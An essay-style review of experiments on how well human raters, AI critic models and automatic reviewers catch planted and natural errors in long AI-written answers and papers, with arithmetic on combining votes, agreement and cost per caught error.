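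The quotations made no reliable difference for these raters. Showing them the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice probably explains much of the raters' improvement, and some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the raters weren't exactly the same people in each wave, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving.

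Practice also makes the study's best combined result harder to interpret. Between the second and third waves, Jain and colleagues reopened the version with quotations to everyone in the pool. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the difficult sentences, and combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. Combining the AI's verdicts with unassisted raters' votes had given 89.3%, but those raters came from the first wave. Practised raters later scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences without quotations, so experience may account for most of the difference.

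### Ratings per hour

The number of ratings per hour fell sharply after the first wave.

| Wave | Sentences rated | Help available | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 611 on which the AI was less sure | None or one of nine forms | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Reopened version with quotations | The same 611 | Quotations | 14.8 | 4.1 |
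| Third | All 1,918 | None or one of three forms | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The table doesn't show how much assistance slows raters down. The second wave left out the sentences on which the AI was most confident, which were probably easier for people too. The rates for the second and third waves average assisted and unassisted groups together, and the raters' experience changed between waves. If the unassisted raters in the third wave also worked more slowly than those in the first, the extra time could explain part of their higher accuracy.

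Comparing groups within the second wave is fairer because they rated the same sentences at about the same time. Every form of assistance made raters slower. Reading the AI's material seems to have taken more time than it saved, perhaps because raters opened the linked pages and checked the evidence themselves.

At the speeds in the table, checking every sentence in a 30-sentence answer would take about 70 to 140 minutes. Few companies could afford this for every answer. Merely allowing raters to search is cheaper, but it may achieve little if they spend only a minute or two on each answer, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did.

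### Experts checking long AI reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted errors in long AI-written research reports and asked PhD-level researchers to check selected sentences against the scientific literature. The researchers worked on reports in their own fields and knew that the task included hidden tests, which they had to pass to receive full pay.

The experts' accuracy on the hidden tests was 60.8%, or 87 of 143 sentences. Of the 143, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were correct. If the experts approved all 23 correct sentences, they caught 64 of the errors (53%). If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 (72.5%). Assuming that the scoring only distinguished supported from unsupported sentences, the detection rate lies between these figures, so even experts with a strong incentive missed more than a quarter of the errors.

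Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent search for evidence and judge the same sentences. When the agent disagreed with an expert, the expert decided whether the agent's reasons or the existing ones were stronger. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after two more rounds with better agents.

Over-reliance was much less of a problem here than in the crowd studies. In the first round, the agent was wrong about 23 sentences that the experts had judged correctly, and the experts kept the right verdict on 19 of them. Their knowledge probably helped, and the order of the task may have helped too, since they had reached their own verdicts before seeing the agent's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. A company that wants to show raters an AI's verdict should therefore probably record the raters' own verdicts first.

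This procedure can't correct errors that the expert and the agent both miss, because there is no disagreement to review. In the first round, both were wrong about 16 of the 143 sentences.

### The missing test of search access

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in long AI answers and randomly given only some raters access to search. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) comes close, since its researchers planted errors in chatbot-style answers and showed crowd workers the answers with sources. But they deliberately used isolated, easy-to-detect errors, and they varied the answers and sources rather than the workers' access to search.

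An experimenter could randomly assign raters to judge whole answers without search, with free search, or with supplied quotations. As in a test of time limits, only some of the planted errors should contradict other parts of the answer. The experimenter should turn off the AI-written summaries that many search engines now place above their results for the free-search group, because raters might over-rely on those too.

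Recording each query and page visit would show why raters missed an error. If they never looked up the false claim, they need help deciding what to check. If they found the right page and still approved the claim, training in how to read and compare sources might help, but better search results won't.

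## Showing raters a list of suspected errors

A model can help raters who don't know which claims to look up. It reads the answer first and lists possible errors, with a reason for each. The rater accepts or rejects each suggestion and can add errors the model missed.

The list may raise detection because checking a specific suspected error is easier than finding one unaided. In an example from *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, someone deliberately wrote a bad summary saying that Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother in the winter of 1990. A model's critique was that the soldiers took her father. A rater who reads that critique has to find only one passage in the source to check it.

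A specific accusation can also persuade raters when it is wrong or irrelevant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a comparison of two answers in which three unassisted raters preferred answer A, as the original participant had. Three others all chose B after reading a model's arguments, including a complaint that A's closing questions about a movie seemed out of place. The raters could not easily refute this complaint because the screen left out the earlier conversation, which might have explained the questions. This case was picked as an illustration, and B may have looked better on what the raters could see, so it doesn't show how often such lists mislead people. But false alarms were common in the story-summary study described earlier, where freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions wrongly failed about 42% of the faithful summaries.

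### Planted flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test on prose, though it used models far weaker than today's. Participants tried to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, each of which answered a question about a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words). A model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including a set with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw.

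Half the raters worked alone. The others saw up to eight distinct criticisms from a model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. Raters could click a button to copy a criticism into their report and then edit it. The writer of each misleading summary then checked whether the raters had found the intended flaw and judged whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without the list | With the list |
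|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Each detection rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gain. Raters with the list still missed the flaw more often than they found it.

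Raters with the list made more criticisms altogether, and the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid criticisms per summary rose by about 70%. All these summaries contained a flaw, so the experiment provides no false alarm rate for clean text and no d′. The summary writers may also have been reluctant to accept criticisms of their work other than the one they had planned.

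The share of model-written summaries that drew at least one criticism rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted errors, so some of the extra criticisms may have been unjustified. Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, so the list prompted raters to report omissions, but the largest increase was in minor flaws.

Raters could take as long as they liked, and those with the list spent about as long as those without it, or slightly longer because they had more criticisms to write. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* calls this comparison of times not very satisfying. The two groups may have used their time differently, since the instructions told everyone to read only as much of the passage as they needed. A rater with eight suggestions might spend the time checking those and read less of the rest.

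The critic was useful even though people's criticisms were more often helpful than its own. OpenAI, where Saunders and colleagues worked, also noted that its models were no better than people at this kind of summarising. A weaker critic can still point out something a particular reader has overlooked.

### Inserted bugs in code

Two years later, another OpenAI team, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), tested the idea on computer programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had a model review the altered code three times. The team asked them to keep only bugs that the model missed at least once, but didn't strictly enforce this.

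The team used such bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. They then compared reviews from CriticGPT, ordinary ChatGPT, contractors working alone, and contractors whose reviews started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. The contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience, and they could run the code and look things up. Other contractors scored the reviews without knowing who had written them.

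The table gives the order of the four groups, which McAleese and colleagues show in charts.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | Median of about 50 minutes |
| Contractor with CriticGPT's comments | About the same as CriticGPT | Between contractor and CriticGPT | No separate figure |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher than contractor | More than contractor with comments | No human time |
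| ChatGPT alone | Higher than contractor, lower than CriticGPT | Most | No human time |

Pairing a person with CriticGPT didn't make the reviews more thorough, but it removed some of the invented bugs. Contractors often deleted suggested comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. If a developer already has a good critic, raters may help mainly by rejecting reports of bugs that don't exist.

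The inserted bugs partly favoured CriticGPT, because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. It had a smaller advantage over ChatGPT on natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely inserted. Contractors also did badly for reasons that might not apply to prose, such as sometimes not knowing a particular programming library. However, the team thought the main reason was that unassisted contractors made fewer comments.

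McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a second person reviewed the answer along with the objection. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

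Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, the problems it found would affect 6% of all answers, the same share that the second raters found alone. Some reviewers may also have accepted flagged problems that weren't real. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading CriticGPT's descriptions of problems that didn't exist.

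In another test, the critic's comments did not significantly help contractors. They saw one correct and one faulty solution to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Each solution came with one critique from an early critic model. McAleese and colleagues think the critics couldn't spot the subtle bugs in these solutions. If a critic misses the real error and raises a plausible objection to each solution, its critiques don't help the rater choose between them.

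### Errors that earlier annotators missed

A more recent study, *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used suggestions to correct an existing set of labels. It started with 1,650 summaries from the DeFacto collection. Earlier annotators had labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source text and explained any inconsistency. The researchers rewrote the explanations so that each described a single error, and removed summaries that were almost entirely fabricated, which left 1,627 errors.

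The researchers then asked a language model to suggest further errors and told it to include doubtful ones, since people would review them all. They reviewed the suggestions themselves, which raised the total by 31%, to 2,131 errors. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent, 128 contained at least one error.

The reviewers dropped 181 other summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. The published totals imply that about 88 of these had been labelled consistent, provided that no summary changed from inconsistent to consistent. By that count, only 284 of the 500 summaries originally labelled consistent kept that label after the review. On 150 summaries that two people reviewed, they agreed 88% of the time (kappa 0.73), so the verdicts on suggestions were fairly reliable but far from certain.

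The increase doesn't measure how much a list improves detection, because nobody reread the summaries without suggestions. A second reading by researchers would probably have found some of the errors anyway. Many of the errors may also have been true statements, because Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted anything the source didn't support. A summary that correctly named an asteroid was inconsistent if the article hadn't named it. The result is more useful as a warning to experimenters to recheck supposedly clean answers from an existing dataset before using them.

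Peisakhovsky and colleagues also used the corrected labels to test four language models from 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. A rater working from its list would see about one false suggestion for every two real ones, and a third of the errors would be missing from the list. The models often reported missing details as errors, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary included. Current models would probably make better lists.

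The models often missed statements that were true but not in the source, apparently because they knew the statements were true. When the researchers replaced these statements with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1%. This suggests that a critic relies partly on its own knowledge, so it might overlook an error it believes. This is most likely when the same model writes both the answer and the list. Planted errors would hide this weakness, because an experimenter chooses false statements regardless of what the model believes. A test of suggestion lists therefore especially needs to include some natural errors made by the model that wrote the answers.

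*ExCritique* (2026), the newest experiment on AI-written explanations, presents a visual tool for examining explanations alongside automatic measures of their quality. In a controlled study with a short time limit, participants identified more problematic examples with this tool than with a simpler one. The tool helps people inspect many explanations, whereas a list points to suspected errors within one answer. Direct evidence about lists on prose with planted errors still comes mainly from the 2022 experiment.

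### Before or after the rater's own reading

Showing the list first saves raters from searching for errors that the model has already found, but it may stop them from searching for others. Saunders and colleagues' raters found about 50% more flaws with the list than without it. They took about as many flaws from the list as unassisted raters found, so they wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own. Part of that drop is harmless, since raters don't need to write down a flaw that is already on the list, but some of it may mean that they stopped looking.

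Raters can read the answer, record the errors they notice and lock their report before they see the list of suspected errors. The list then can't influence their first search, and an experimenter can measure what it adds for each rater. This takes longer than showing the list at the start. Some of the gain may also come from looking at the answer again, so a comparison group should reread the answer and review its reports without a list.

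In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts in Taiwan scored teaching videos without help, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. For rating long answers, this order seems safer when the developer most wants to catch errors that the critic model misses. If the budget allows only one reading and the critic is reliable, showing the list first may catch more errors per hour.

### How many suggestions to show

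A longer list is more likely to include the planted error but also flags more errors that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues observed this trade-off in their critic models and built a search method that lets a developer choose the list's length. At the setting they used most, CriticGPT made about four comments per answer. Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced being thorough against inventing problems better than the critics alone did at any setting.

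Even a careful rater will accept some false suggestions. Suppose raters accept each one with a 10% chance, independently of the others. With four false suggestions, they will report an error in 34% of clean answers (1 − 0.9⁴), and with eight, in 57%. The model should therefore be free to return an empty list, unlike Saunders and colleagues' critic, which had to produce criticisms even when a summary was perfect.

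Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for deciding which suggestions are worth showing. They developed the automatic code reviewer that OpenAI later put into use. A suggestion is worthwhile if

P·S − V − (1 − P)·F > 0,

where P is the probability that it is correct, S is what catching the error saves, V is the cost of checking the suggestion, and F is the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives a minimum probability:

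P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose that catching an error saves the equivalent of 10 minutes' work, checking a suggestion takes one minute, and a false alarm wastes another five. The model should then show only suggestions with at least a 40% chance of being right. If raters have a source and wrongly accept only one false suggestion in five, a false alarm wastes an average of one minute instead of five, and the minimum chance falls to about 18%. A developer can therefore show longer lists to raters who are good at rejecting false suggestions.

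Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure leaves out bugs the reviewer missed and may include unnecessary changes, so it isn't a detection rate. Paid raters can't ignore the list as easily, but a tired rater might accept or reject everything on it to finish sooner.

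### Reasons and false suggestions

Requiring a reason for each rejection stops raters from dismissing a correct suggestion without checking it. But if they can accept a suggestion with a click, the requirement also makes accepting easier than rejecting. Similarly, raters using Saunders and colleagues' interface could adopt a criticism with one click but had to write their own from scratch. They edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted. It is probably better to require the same evidence for both decisions, such as the sentence from a source that settles the question. None of these experiments compared lists with and without required reasons.

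An experimenter can add false suggestions to the list to find out whether raters check them. *EduPanel* did something similar by changing 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The researchers chose changes that the experts could check against the video, so an expert who accepted one had either not checked it or misjudged the evidence.

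In a rating protocol, the false suggestions should flag correct statements as errors and sound as plausible as the model's own mistakes. Obviously wrong suggestions would make raters look more careful than they are, and too many false ones would lead raters to distrust the whole list. The experimenter should also leave some planted errors off the list. Raters who reject every false suggestion but never find an unlisted error are checking the list but not the rest of the answer.

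## Combining raters, reading agreement and costing each caught error

When several raters read the same answer under any of these protocols, the developer needs a rule for combining their reports into one verdict. The choice of rule can more than double the detection rate, even if the raters do nothing differently. It also affects how much the developer pays for each error caught.

Much of this section is arithmetic. The human data come from two studies of natural errors, and the results for automatic reviewers come from errors planted in scientific papers.

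### How the rule changes detection

Suppose three raters each report 40% of planted errors and wrongly flag 10% of clean answers, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Flawed answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Any of the three objects | 78% | 27% | 1.40 |
| At least two object | 35% | 3% | 1.53 |
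| All three object | 6% | 0.1% | 1.57 |

If one objection is enough, an error escapes only when all three raters miss it, so detection is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. A majority vote catches the error when two or three raters object, which happens 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35% of the time. A majority vote of three raters would therefore catch fewer errors than a single rater, who catches 40%. The majority vote's higher d′ comes from the steep fall in false alarms.

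A majority vote reduces false alarms when each rater's false alarm rate is below 50%, but it improves detection only if each rater catches more than half of the errors, and lowers it if each catches fewer than half. With three independent raters, detection would rise from 60% to 65%, or from 75% to 84%.

With an even number of raters, the result depends on how the developer treats ties. Two of the raters in the table would catch 64% of errors if a tie counts as a flag, and 16% if it counts as a pass.

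The developer can also have a reviewer check every answer that any rater flags. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and rejects 80% of the false ones. Three raters and the reviewer would catch 71% of errors and wrongly reject about 5% of clean answers. This catches more errors than a majority vote, with only slightly more false alarms. When coverage matters, Subbiah and colleagues similarly recommend using a protocol that finds many errors and then filtering out the false reports. They find the filtering easier when raters have marked and explained each error.

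In their own data, requiring all three freelancers to mark the same sentence, instead of at least two, would have cut the number of summaries that failed the sentence-by-sentence check from 35 to 14.

Requiring only a few objections to fail an answer can't make up for raters who hardly ever object. Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of Subbiah and colleagues' summaries, even though two objections from a group of four were enough to fail one.

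### Why extra raters add less than the arithmetic suggests

Real raters tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious and each rater catches 75% of them, while the other half are subtle and each rater catches 5%. The average is still 40%. But flagging an answer when any of three raters objects catches 56% of the errors, instead of the 78% it would catch if all errors were equally hard to notice, because a second and third reading add little for either the obvious errors or the subtle ones. A majority vote catches 43%, slightly more than one rater alone, and almost all of the errors it catches are obvious.

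Majority voting improved accuracy in Jain and colleagues' study of sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Voting helped because most raters were right about most sentences. If five raters had each been right 75.1% of the time on every sentence, independently of each other, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that many raters were wrong about the same sentences. When most people misjudge a sentence, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

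Voting raised accuracy more in a later round, when raters used quotations from the web to judge the 280 most difficult sentences. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 84.5%, short of the 90% that five independent raters would reach.

These figures combine accuracy on true and false sentences, so they don't show whether voting caught more false ones. Voting could have reduced wrong objections to true sentences while losing some correct objections to false ones. Jain and colleagues also counted a tie as "inaccurate", which favours detection. At the first round's speed, 5.5 ratings would take about 13 minutes of work per sentence, against 2.4 for a single rating.

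Raters who follow the same protocol probably miss similar errors, so a developer may catch more by varying the protocol than by adding raters. In *STORYSUMM*, the sentence checkers flagged 35 of the 60 summaries that the expanded reference counted as flawed. Adding the experts' verdicts brought the total to 54, and the freelancers who saw suggested errors flagged the last six. The true coverage is lower than these counts suggest, because the reference omits errors that every group missed.

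### Agreement and detection

If two raters catch the same four of ten planted errors and miss the same six, their kappa is 1 and each has a detection rate of 40%. Adding the second rater doesn't raise the detection rate, whichever rule the developer uses to combine their ratings.

If they instead catch four different errors each, they agree only on the two that both miss, or 20% of the errors. The expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%, so kappa is (0.20 − 0.52)/0.48, or about −0.67. Together, the raters catch eight of the ten errors. A developer who chose the pair with higher agreement would catch half as many errors.

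Raters may disagree because they notice different errors or because they object at random, so low agreement isn't a good sign in itself. Testing raters on answers with planted errors and on error-free copies of the same answers can distinguish the two cases. Combining their reports will raise hits much more than false alarms if they notice different errors, but will raise both together if they are guessing.

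In *STORYSUMM*, the groups whose raters agreed least caught flawed summaries most often. Kappa was 0.85 for the sentence checkers, who caught the fewest flawed summaries, and 0.27 for the experts before they discussed their verdicts. It was 0.23 for the freelancers who were given suggested errors, who caught the most but also raised the most false alarms.

The sentence checkers' higher kappa doesn't show that they were more consistent readers, because they judged sentences while the other groups judged whole summaries. The same marks can produce very different kappas depending on whether agreement is calculated per sentence or per summary.

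| What the raters flag | Kappa by sentence | Kappa by answer |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence in each of the same five answers, but a different sentence in two of them | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| The same six sentences in one very bad answer, plus one sentence in each of two other answers that the other rater passes | 0.73 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the raters agree about which answers are flawed but not always about where the flaws are. In the second, the six shared flags largely determine the sentence kappa but count as only one answer, and the raters disagree about four of the other nine, so the answer kappa is close to zero. Kappa also depends on how common flags are, since that determines the agreement expected by chance.

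To compare rater agreement under two protocols, an experimenter should convert both sets of verdicts to the same unit. For sentence checks, this means treating any flagged sentence as an objection to the whole answer. The experimenter should convert each rater's checks separately and calculate kappa before applying the two-of-three rule, which leaves only one verdict per answer.

### Cost per caught error

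The cost of catching an error includes the time that someone spends checking false alarms. If each flawed answer contains one error, the cost per caught error is

[a + v(πH + (1 − π)F)] / (πH).

Here a is the cost of having all the raters read one answer, v is the cost of checking one flag, and π is the share of answers that contain an error. H and F are the detection and false alarm rates of the raters' combined verdicts. The numerator is the average spending per answer, and the denominator is the average number of errors caught per answer. If the checker wrongly rejects some correct flags, the developer must reduce H to match.

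*STORYSUMM*'s three sentence checkers received $300 in total for 96 summaries, so a is $3.125 per summary. They caught 35 flawed summaries, so if checking the flags costs nothing, each catch cost $300/35, or about $8.57.

The experts spent about ten hours on their verdicts and caught 43 flawed summaries. At an assumed $30 an hour, each one caught cost about $7 if ten hours was their combined time, or $21 if each of the three experts spent ten hours. Experts can therefore cost less per caught error than cheaper raters if they work quickly enough.

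The $8.57 figure depends on flawed summaries being very common (60 of 96). The table shows what would happen if flawed summaries were rarer and annotators still caught 58% of them. The last two columns assume that annotators wrongly fail 5% of faithful summaries, and the final column also assumes checking each flag costs $3.

| Share of summaries with an error | Cost per catch without checking flags | False flags per catch | Cost per catch with checking |
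|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | $8.57 | 0.05 | $11.73 |
| 25% | $21.43 | 0.26 | $25.20 |
| 10% | $53.57 | 0.77 | $58.89 |
| 1% | $535.71 | 8.5 | $564.17 |

Most of the increase comes from paying people to read summaries that contain no error. The true increase could be larger, because people often miss more errors when errors are rare.

The freelancers who saw suggested errors raised many false alarms, wrongly failing about 0.3 summaries for each flawed one they caught. If their detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, that number would rise to 4.5 if 10% of summaries were flawed, and to about 50 if 1% were.

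Choosing a protocol by its average cost per caught error can also favour one that catches very few errors. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, 100 of them flawed, and the three raters from the first table. Each reading costs $1 and each check of a flag costs $3.

- **One rater** catches 40 errors for $1,390, or about $35 each.
- **Three raters, any of whom can flag an answer,** catch 78 errors for $3,967, or about $51 each.
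- **Three raters with a majority vote** catch 35 errors for $3,181, or about $90 each.

Using one rater costs the least per caught error but misses 60 errors. The second option catches about 38 more for an extra $2,577, or roughly $67 each. The extra readings are worth paying for if a missed error would cost the developer more than that. The majority vote costs more than one rater and catches fewer errors, but it produces about 25 false flags instead of 90.

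### What automatic reviewers caught in 2026

An automatic reviewer is a program that uses language models to read a document and list its problems. It costs far less per reading than a person. Several studies in 2026 planted errors in scientific papers to measure how many of the errors these programs catch.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, and the worst system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper with a single prompt, and 71.6% in a program that checked one passage at a time against nearby text and a running summary.

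The table compares the best results from these and three other tests.

| Material | Best system or condition | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Papers from eight fields | GPT-5.5, one passage at a time | 71.6% |
| Astrophysics preprints | Skepthical, which combines several models with code and retrieval | 70.6% |
| Machine-learning preprints | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |
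| Papers with faulty logic | ProReviewer, which keeps a log of evidence as it reads | 27% |
| Machine-learning conference papers | Two open models told to cross-check claims | 22.2% |

The two sets of preprints come from Zubeldia and colleagues. The result for faulty logic comes from *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), where the strongest competing system caught 21%. The last row comes from Alharbi, whose two models caught only 12.1% without the instruction to cross-check.

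The gap between about 70% and 25% is partly due to the models. Alharbi used older open models, and Fang and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters. But the errors differed too, so we can't use the table to rank the systems. None of these tests had people look for the same errors, so they don't show whether the programs do better than human raters.

The programs that score these tests can also make mistakes. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 papers and had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether a review had identified each one. In a check of its judgments, o3 recognised 86.8% of one review system's correct detections and almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper with finding a planted contradiction. A measured detection rate of 60% could therefore mean a true rate of about 69%.

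### Pooling automatic reviewers

Combining different models catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times on the same papers and found no additional errors, but pooling the different models raised the total from 71 to 91. Adding the commercial tools brought it to 93. Zubeldia and colleagues also found that different systems caught partly different errors in astrophysics. The correlation between two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that they caught exactly the same errors.

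Models still miss many of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues' six models each caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of errors. Together they caught 83.3%, but they would have caught more than 99% if their misses had been independent.

All seven errors that escaped every system in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Adding more models of the same kind may not help catch such errors, but a list of required facts might.

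Pooling also combines the systems' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The 11 systems in his main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Many were probably duplicates, and others may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but someone would have to read them to find out.

The time spent checking comments can greatly change the cost. Litvak reports about four cents per error for GPT-5.5, which excludes that time. The last column below adds 50 cents per comment, for one minute of checking at $30 an hour. One minute is optimistic for a comment on a scientific paper.

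| System | Errors caught | Comments | Published cost per error | Cost per error with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.04 | $3.65 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.05 | $5.38 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 | about $8.77 | $11.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.08 | $2.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.001 | $2.78 |

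Human time makes up almost all of the cost of the general-purpose models once checking is included. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash made far fewer comments than GPT-5.5 and cost less per caught error with checking included, but they also caught fewer errors. The calculation excludes the value of comments that identified real flaws in the original papers.

Users of Nguyen and colleagues' program complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks, but their votes on its comments were favorable by 1.44 to 1. These votes don't give a false alarm rate, because users chose which comments to vote on.

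Zubeldia and colleagues did test clean papers. A prompt with a short checklist of error types raised GPT-5.5's detection in astrophysics from 60.5% to 68.9%, but false comments rose from 8.7% to 17.1% of its comments on clean papers. A prompt with much longer instructions lowered that share to 3.4%, with detection at 61.3%.

### Combining people with an automatic reviewer

A developer can count an answer as flagged whenever either a human rater or a program flags it, but this keeps every false alarm from both. Suppose the rater catches 40% of errors and flags 10% of clean answers, and the program catches 70% and flags 20%. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 82% of errors and flag 28% of clean answers.

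Having a person check the program's flags should reduce the false alarms. If that person accepts 85% of the program's correct flags and 25% of its false ones, the combination catches 76% of errors and flags 14% of clean answers, so d′ rises from about 1.5 to 1.75. These rates are invented, and the gain depends on how well the person can tell correct flags from false ones. A person who accepts every flag brings the false alarm rate back to 28%.

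As with a list of suspected errors, raters should record their own objections before they see the program's. Someone should then check each disagreement against the answer or a source. If the budget allows, a second person should do this, because raters may defend their own verdicts. The checker should look most closely at the kinds of objection that are often wrong. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to clean machine-learning papers. Only 3% of the more general objections were false.

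Sending people only the cases where the program's confidence is low takes less time. Jain and colleagues did this with the 280 sentences on which their AI had the lowest confidence. At the average speed of the first round, rating those sentences would take about 61 hours, compared with 419 hours for the full set. The raters' votes corrected about 30 more verdicts than they made wrong, so each net correction took roughly two hours of work.

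This arrangement leaves the program's confident mistakes in place. The published figures imply that the program was wrong about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, or 7.6%. Even if people had judged the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. A developer who relies on a program this way should also send people a random sample of its confident verdicts. At the error rate in Jain's study, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 mistakes.
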